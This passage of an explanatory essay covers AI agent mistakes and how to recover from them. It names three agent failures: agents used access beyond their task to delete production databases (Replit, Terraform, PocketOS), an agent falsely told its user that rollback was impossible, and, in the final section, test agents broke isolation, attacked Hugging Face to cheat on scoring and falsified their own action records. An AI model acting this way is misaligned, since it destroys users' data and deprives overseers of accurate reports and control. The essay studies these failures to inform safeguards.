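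Lemkin then asked whether he could restore the database, and the agent replied that this was impossible. He believed it at first but tried anyway, and "the rollback did work", he wrote in a post that LatestLY reproduced. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation described the rollback feature.

The agent's false answer that a rollback was impossible was potentially more harmful than the deletion. Neon, whose databases Replit uses, typically keeps the history needed for a rollback for up to seven days. If Lemkin had believed the agent for longer than that, he might have lost the chance to restore the data. Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from live ones and improving its rollback system.

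### The wrong list of things to delete

Alexey Grigorev runs an online course platform that held two and a half years of students' homework. On 26 February 2026 he was using Claude Code to set up a second website. His account, *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* (alexeyondata), lets readers follow the error step by step.

Grigorev managed his servers with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud services according to a "state file" that lists what already exists. The agent had advised him to keep the new website separate from the course platform, but he put them together to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

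The first error, which Fortune (2026) called a small setup mistake on a new laptop, was that Grigorev had left the state file on his old computer. Without it, Terraform treated the existing platform as missing and began to build another. Grigorev noticed the long list of new services and stopped the process, but Terraform had already created some duplicates. He asked the agent to delete only those.

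While the agent worked, Grigorev copied the old state file to the new laptop so that the agent could compare the two sets of services. The agent unpacked the file and, without Grigorev noticing, replaced the current one with it. Terraform's list now contained the real platform. The agent then proposed "terraform destroy", a command that deletes everything on the list, as a cleaner way to finish the job. This seemed logical to Grigorev because Terraform had created the duplicates, so he let the agent run it.

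The command deleted the whole platform, including the database and its automatic backups. Each step had made sense given the one before it, as with the fraud finding against Colin. The mistake was in the list, which nobody checked again after the agent replaced it.

Grigorev could no longer see any backups, but Amazon, which hosted the platform, found one. Amazon restored the database 24 hours after the deletion, including one table with 1,943,200 rows. To get help quickly, he had to buy a support plan that added about 10% to his bill.

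### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental firms. On 24 April 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, found a login mismatch while working in a test environment and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. Crane, the company's founder, describes what followed in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The agent searched for an access key and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the key to manage web addresses, but the key also gave full control over the company's account with Railway, its hosting provider. The agent used the key to delete the volume that held the live database, which took nine seconds.

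A delay before deletion could have saved the data. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that anyone who deleted a volume through the company's website had 48 hours to undo it. Railway had built that protection for people, but the agent sent its instruction directly, as programs do, and that route deleted volumes immediately with no undo.

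The backups also seemed to be gone, so PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars, but the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Tom's Hardware reported that Railway later recovered the data from its own copies, apparently in full. The recovery did not undo the disruption on Saturday. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to all deletions, including those of backups.

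Lemkin, Grigorev and Crane all got their data back because a hosting company had kept another copy. In November 2026, law professor William Baude recovered his syllabus and a year of lecture notes through the storage service Dropbox after losing them when he asked Claude to renumber some pages, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. A television production seems not to have recovered its work. An agent reportedly wiped a finished season weeks before release, and the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* states that the show can't air. A handful of accidents that made the news is not enough to calculate a recovery rate.

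### Saved states

The most direct remedy is to save a copy before the agent acts. Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* describes a system that automatically saves an app's code, files and connected databases, along with the conversation with the agent. But a rollback discards every later change, including the user's own edits, so it can destroy legitimate work, like restoring the shared report.

Backups also need protection from the agent. Grigorev now keeps some that Terraform doesn't control. Every night, an automatic process builds a new database from the latest backup, runs a query to check that the database works, and switches it off so he pays only for storage. He has also stopped letting agents run Terraform commands, though he loses much of the convenience he wanted from an agent.

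Recovery has received less attention than other parts of agent design. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions and calls rollback "the rarest capability". *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examines 63 public documents about agents, mostly research papers. It finds that 37 clearly describe how to monitor an agent's actions and two clearly describe how to recover from them. Companies may have recovery methods they haven't made public.

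### Compensating steps

Restoring a saved state can't reverse an action in someone else's system, such as Farah's flight. Both Zhai and colleagues and Yang and colleagues borrow a solution from databases, the "saga", which Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem introduced in 1987. A database normally treats a group of changes as all or nothing and may lock the affected records until it finishes, which is impractical for a process that takes hours. A saga divides the process into steps that take effect one at a time, and pairs each with a compensating step. If the fourth step fails, the system runs the compensating steps for the third, second and first, in that order.

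Developers have to write and test a compensating step for every action, and some of these steps cost money or fail. Other people may also act on the intermediate results before the system withdraws them. The order of the actions therefore matters. If Farah's agent changes the flight first and emails the client last, anyone who notices the mistake in between can fix everything for $80. That isn't possible if the agent sends the email first, because the price list is already out.

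Zhai and colleagues tested a related method on simulated tasks in which the user changed the instructions partway through. Their agent went back only to just before the first action that conflicted with the new instructions, and compensated for the actions it had taken from there. It did about as well as an agent that started over, and discarded about one-fifteenth as many completed steps. The simulation supplied the reversibility of each tool, which the draft labels for real tools show is hard to judge correctly.

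Labels may also lead people to trust an agent more, which is useful only if the labels are accurate. Yang and colleagues gave 37 people an interface that marked actions as reversible, compensable or irreversible and also let them specify what the agent must leave alone. The participants trusted the agent more and felt more able to recover from mistakes than with an ordinary chat interface, although the agent's results were the same in both.

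### Delays

A delay before an action takes effect lets people cancel it, as long as someone checks during that time. Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes, so even a one-hour delay would have been enough for PocketOS. A 48-hour delay doesn't help if nobody notices the deletion for a month.

Delays can also make some irreversible actions reversible for a while. If Farah's email program held each message for ten minutes, she could still remove the price list. Delays require extra storage, slow the work, and sometimes create a new risk. If someone deletes a customer's medical file because it was in the wrong place, a delay would leave it there longer.

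### Asking for approval

Waghmare and Sufi propose matching the agent's freedom to the class of action. The agent could act alone when a tool changes nothing, and could notify the user afterward when the change is restorable. Anything harder to undo would require permission or, if the agent can compensate for the action, a budget approved in advance.

They estimated how often such a policy would interrupt people by applying one version of it to recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, on two sets of test tasks. This version required approval for every action in the last three classes. Once the agent had read any data, the policy also treated actions that could send information to unapproved destinations as irreversible. In 1,209 harmless runs, it would have triggered 1,904 approval requests, or about 1.6 per run. Of the 770 harmless runs in which the agent had succeeded, 119 would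 have finished without a request.

| Policy | Requests per harmless run | Attack actions stopped for approval |
|---|---|---|
| Ask only about severe actions | 0.90 | 9 of 29 |
| Ask before anything that writes | 1.57 | 18 of 29 |
| Ask according to reversibility | 1.57 | 29 of 29 |

The last column covers runs in which an attacker had misled the agent and the researchers could identify the action responsible. Sorting actions by reversibility caught more of these than asking before any action that writes data, but it didn't reduce the number of requests. All 11 extra catches came from treating visits to web pages as a way for data to leak. Saving copies of private files before the agent added to them would have removed one of the 1,904 requests.

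At this rate, someone supervising 32 harmless runs in a row would receive about 50 requests, enough to make approval fatigue a serious concern. Nobody answered the requests in this replay, so it can't show how many mistakes people would have caught.

Anthropic argues that people should be able to step in when it matters, rather than have to approve every action. Experienced Claude Code users already work this way. They let it run without approvals in over 40% of sessions and interrupt it in about 9% of turns, compared with about 20% and 5% for newer users. This suits a long series of edits that a programmer can reverse. Being able to interrupt wouldn't have helped PocketOS, because nobody can interrupt a single instruction that takes nine seconds. As Shi and DiFranzo point out, a check that comes after a payment or a sent message is too late.

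Grigorev had time to stop "terraform destroy", but he thought it would delete only the duplicates. Terraform normally prints a list of everything it is about to delete and waits for confirmation. The command that wiped his platform ran with automatic approval, which skips that pause.

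## Could compounding errors cause a catastrophe?

The accidents at Replit and PocketOS each hurt one company and its customers, and backups limited the damage. An error could do far more harm in a chain that moves too fast for people to step in, where each stage acts on the previous stage's output with no slack, many organisations use the same model, and nobody can undo the final step. Nuclear warning systems, financial markets and military targeting each have some of these features.

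### Normal accidents

After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some technologies are bound to have accidents because they combine interactive complexity with tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect each other in ways nobody planned or expected. Tight coupling means that there is little time to stop a failure before it reaches the next part. Trivial failures can then combine into a serious one, even if each has its own backup. Perrow called these "normal accidents", meaning that they are inevitable in such systems, even if they are rare.

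His theory fits PocketOS well, because nobody had expected the agent to come across the access key and the deletion took effect at once. It fits Robodebt less well, because weeks passed between a letter and a debt. Officials had plenty of time to stop the error but didn't use it.

The theory is hard to test because someone can always say that a system without accidents has been lucky so far. Perrow also accepted that people can change a system's properties. Better organisation and technology made air traffic control less complex and less tightly coupled. Railway's 48-hour delay did the same for deletions.

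### The same model in many places

Suppose five employers each wrongly reject 10% of good applicants. If their mistakes are independent, all five will reject one good applicant in 100,000. If they all use the same model, all five will reject one in ten. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues call this pattern "outcome homogenization" in *Picking on the Same Person* (2022). In their tests, models that shared training data were more likely to fail the same people. Results were mixed for models that developers had adapted from one general-purpose model.

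Kleinberg and Raghavan prove in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that employers can make worse hires overall by sharing an algorithm, even if it is more accurate than the human judgement it replaces. When two firms hire in turn from the same ranking, the second gets the algorithm's next choice, and a mistake in the ranking can mislead both. A second firm that ranks the candidates itself adds an independent judgement. Yet each firm may do better by adopting the algorithm whatever the other does, in which case both adopt it.

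The loss may be modest. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates an upper limit on the loss for one kind of hiring market and concludes that monoculture there doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare.

Average losses are a poor guide to the risk of catastrophe. Imagine 100 power companies whose control software each has a 1% chance of failing on a given day. On average, one company fails per day, whether or not they share software. If the failures are independent, the chance that ten or more companies fail on the same day is less than one in a million. If all 100 run the same model and its failures affect every company at once, there is a 1% chance each day that they all fail. Models from different developers also tend to make the same mistakes, so using several suppliers reduces this risk less than it would if their errors were independent.

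### Four nuclear false alarms

At about 3 a.m. on 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the US–Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed hundreds of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. UPI (2019) reports that the computers had treated a drill as a real attack. The system automatically sent the warning on to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain, according to a memorandum for the president published by the National Security Archive.

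The automatic transmission made the error more convincing. Wright (2015) points out in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that the warning didn't look like a local glitch because it appeared in more than one place. The centres seemed to confirm one another, but they were all showing the same false data.

Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, was about to call the president when he learned that the alarm was false, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*. Officers had checked with the crews of the warning satellites and radars, who saw no missiles. This check used the original evidence, not just the previous stage's output.

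A faulty computer chip caused two more false alarms in June 1980, and bomber crews started their engines. Time reports that Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Carter the automated parts of the system might mislead people again, but that nobody would take an irreversible step because of ambiguous computer information. In September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report a malfunction, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had probably triggered the alarm.

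People stopped all four alarms, but four successes are weak evidence that they would always do so. If the people at the last stage had only an 84% chance of stopping each alarm, they would still have had an even chance of stopping all four. An Arms Control Association essay attributes the outcome to luck, which probably mattered, but so did the separate sensors and the few minutes available to check them. A system that launched missiles automatically would have had these safeguards only if its designers had built them in.

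### The flash crash

On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones share index fell by nearly 1,000 points, then recovered to close down 348, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010). US regulators traced the fall to a program that was selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are bets on the future level of a share index. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*.

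That rule assumes that high volume means there are plenty of willing buyers. If traders exchange 10,000 contracts in one minute, the selling program sells 900 in the next. If high-speed trading programs then double the volume by passing the same contracts back and forth, the selling program sells 1,800, although no new buyer has appeared.

Something close to this happened in the E-Mini flash crash. In 14 seconds, high-speed traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the total volume, but bought only about 200 more than they sold, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The exchange's automatic safeguard then paused E-Mini trading for five seconds, which was long enough for buyers to return, and prices began to recover.

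The programs were following their rules, so the harm came from how the rules interacted, as Perrow's theory would predict. But the selling program may not have been the only cause. Prosecutors later charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to the crash by placing orders he intended to cancel.

Many of the effects could be reversed, unlike those of a missile strike. Exchanges cancelled thousands of trades made at extreme prices, though people who had sold at less extreme but still bad prices kept their losses. The pause also worked without anyone needing to understand the problem in time, which makes it a better model for a safeguard on fast AI agents than a human reviewer.

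### AI-assisted military targeting

In war, the last step in a chain of decisions can kill people, and outsiders can seldom check the earlier steps. Much of the reporting on Lavender, a tool that Israel used in Gaza, is disputed for this reason. Unnamed Israeli intelligence officers said that Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how many characteristics they shared with militants. They said that its list of potential targets reached 37,000 people, that the military knew the tool was only 90% accurate, and that reviewers spent seconds on each name, mostly to confirm that the person was a man. Fortune (2024) couldn't verify their accounts. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* reports that each review took about 20 seconds. If 90% was the list's precision, about 3,700 people on it weren't militants. At 20 seconds per name, one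 officer could have approved the whole list in about 206 hours.

Israel's military denies using AI to identify militants or predict who is one. It describes the tool as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it may attack. Its directives require analysts to check each target independently, but they don't show how long the checks take in practice. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the military doesn't appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four of the military's digital tools relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* cautions that nobody without access to the Israeli systems can fully check either side's claims.

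The United States has been more open about using AI in its 2026 war on Iran. US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about one every four minutes, according to figures in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). Many officers work at once, so this isn't the time they spent on each target. The officers used the Maven Smart System, a Palantir program that combines intelligence, identifies targets and suggests weapons. Admiral Brad Cooper, the US commander in the region, said such tools help leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react".

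On the first day, 28 February, US missiles hit an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab. A letter from the Office of Senator Schiff (2026) cites reports that at least 175 people were killed, about 120 of them children. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults were killed, according to a CNN story carried by KEYT.

The error was years old. Air Force Times reports that the school stood within a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard until a wall separated it from the compound between 2013 and 2016. An American analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019, but the note never reached the target database, according to Los Angeles Times findings cited by The Decoder. CNN reported that commanders also bypassed warnings that their target data was out of date. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* points out that anyone who saw only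 the old information had little reason to doubt it. The reviewers were in much the same position as Colin's caseworker, except that they could have checked the school's own website.

How much AI contributed is less clear. Officials told The New York Times (2026) in March that human error was the likely cause, and Semafor's sources agreed. In September, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg account of an unreleased Pentagon review. The review listed several causes, including overreliance on AI, outdated satellite imagery and staff cuts, so the headline overstates the findings. Both accounts could be right, because people left the false record in place and software may have helped it lead to a strike before anyone checked it.

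Witnesses told Congress that month that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of such decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). There is little direct evidence on whether AI makes strikes more or less accurate. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found that civilian harm rose when the United States introduced early AI targeting in Somalia, with no evidence that the technology reduced it. The rise alone doesn't prove that AI was responsible, since the campaign may have changed in other ways.

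### Could many smaller failures add up?

Apart from the nuclear alarms, none of these errors threatened humanity by itself. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) argues that smaller failures could together cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a decline from which humanity could never recover. In her decisive hypothesis, a superintelligent AI causes such a catastrophe abruptly. In her accumulative hypothesis, many lesser disruptions weaken society until some event triggers a collapse. "Accumulative" here includes propagation and escalation, because the disruptions spread and make each other worse.

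Her example is set in 2040. AI-generated fakes have made people distrust what they read, automation has eliminated many jobs, and trading systems have destabilised markets. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, distrust hinders the response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

Whether damage builds up like this depends on how fast society repairs it. Suppose new failures add 10 units of damage a year and institutions repair 20% of the total each year. The damage then levels off at 50 units, where repairs match new failures. If the damage also weakens the institutions, so that they repair only 15%, it levels off at about 67. If society collapses at 60, that drop in the repair rate is enough to cause collapse. Kasirzadeh argues that accumulated damage would reduce society's capacity to correct itself, but nobody has measured these rates or knows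 where the threshold lies.

One objection is that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected and points to how quickly COVID-19 spread and disrupted economies. The pandemic supports the claim that harm can spread, but most economies recovered, so it is weaker evidence that harm can become permanent.

Institutions also learn from failures. After the flash crash, US regulators introduced automatic trading pauses for individual shares. HMRC restored thousands of child benefit payments within weeks of noticing its mistake. But correction can be slow when the people responsible have reasons to resist it, as in Robodebt, and it comes too late if the first failure is irreversible.

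Differences between systems provide some protection, because an error that causes one to fail may not cause another to fail. Monoculture weakens this protection. People also have time to notice slow harms, but noticing them isn't enough to stop them. Kasirzadeh compares her hypothesis to climate change, which scientists noticed decades ago and governments still haven't stopped.

Critics can also object that the combined effects of these disruptions are too complex to predict. Kasirzadeh answers that this is a reason to monitor how the disruptions interact, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole system. Such monitoring would be useful even if her argument about existential risk is wrong. Her scenario shows that such a collapse is conceivable but doesn't establish how likely it is. It also depends on a deliberate cyberattack, not only on mistakes. Compounding errors seem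 more likely to leave society poorly prepared for a crisis than to destroy it by themselves.

### Mistakes and unwanted aims

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat.

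The agents acted partly on a false belief that the scoring system would check whether they had solved the tasks in the intended way, and much of their joint work was an attempt to get around that check. But they also recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. Correct wage records would have removed the case against Colin, whereas correcting the agents' belief would have removed one obstacle to cheating without changing their aim to cheat.

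An agent that has made an honest mistake will usually change course when a gate supplies the right information, but one with an unwanted aim may try to get around the gate. The agents in this incident researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and Wijk and colleagues found some small-scale falsification in about 7% of the records they evaluated. Reviewers therefore need evidence that the agent can't alter, and developers have to both restrict the agent's access and change the training that produced the aim.
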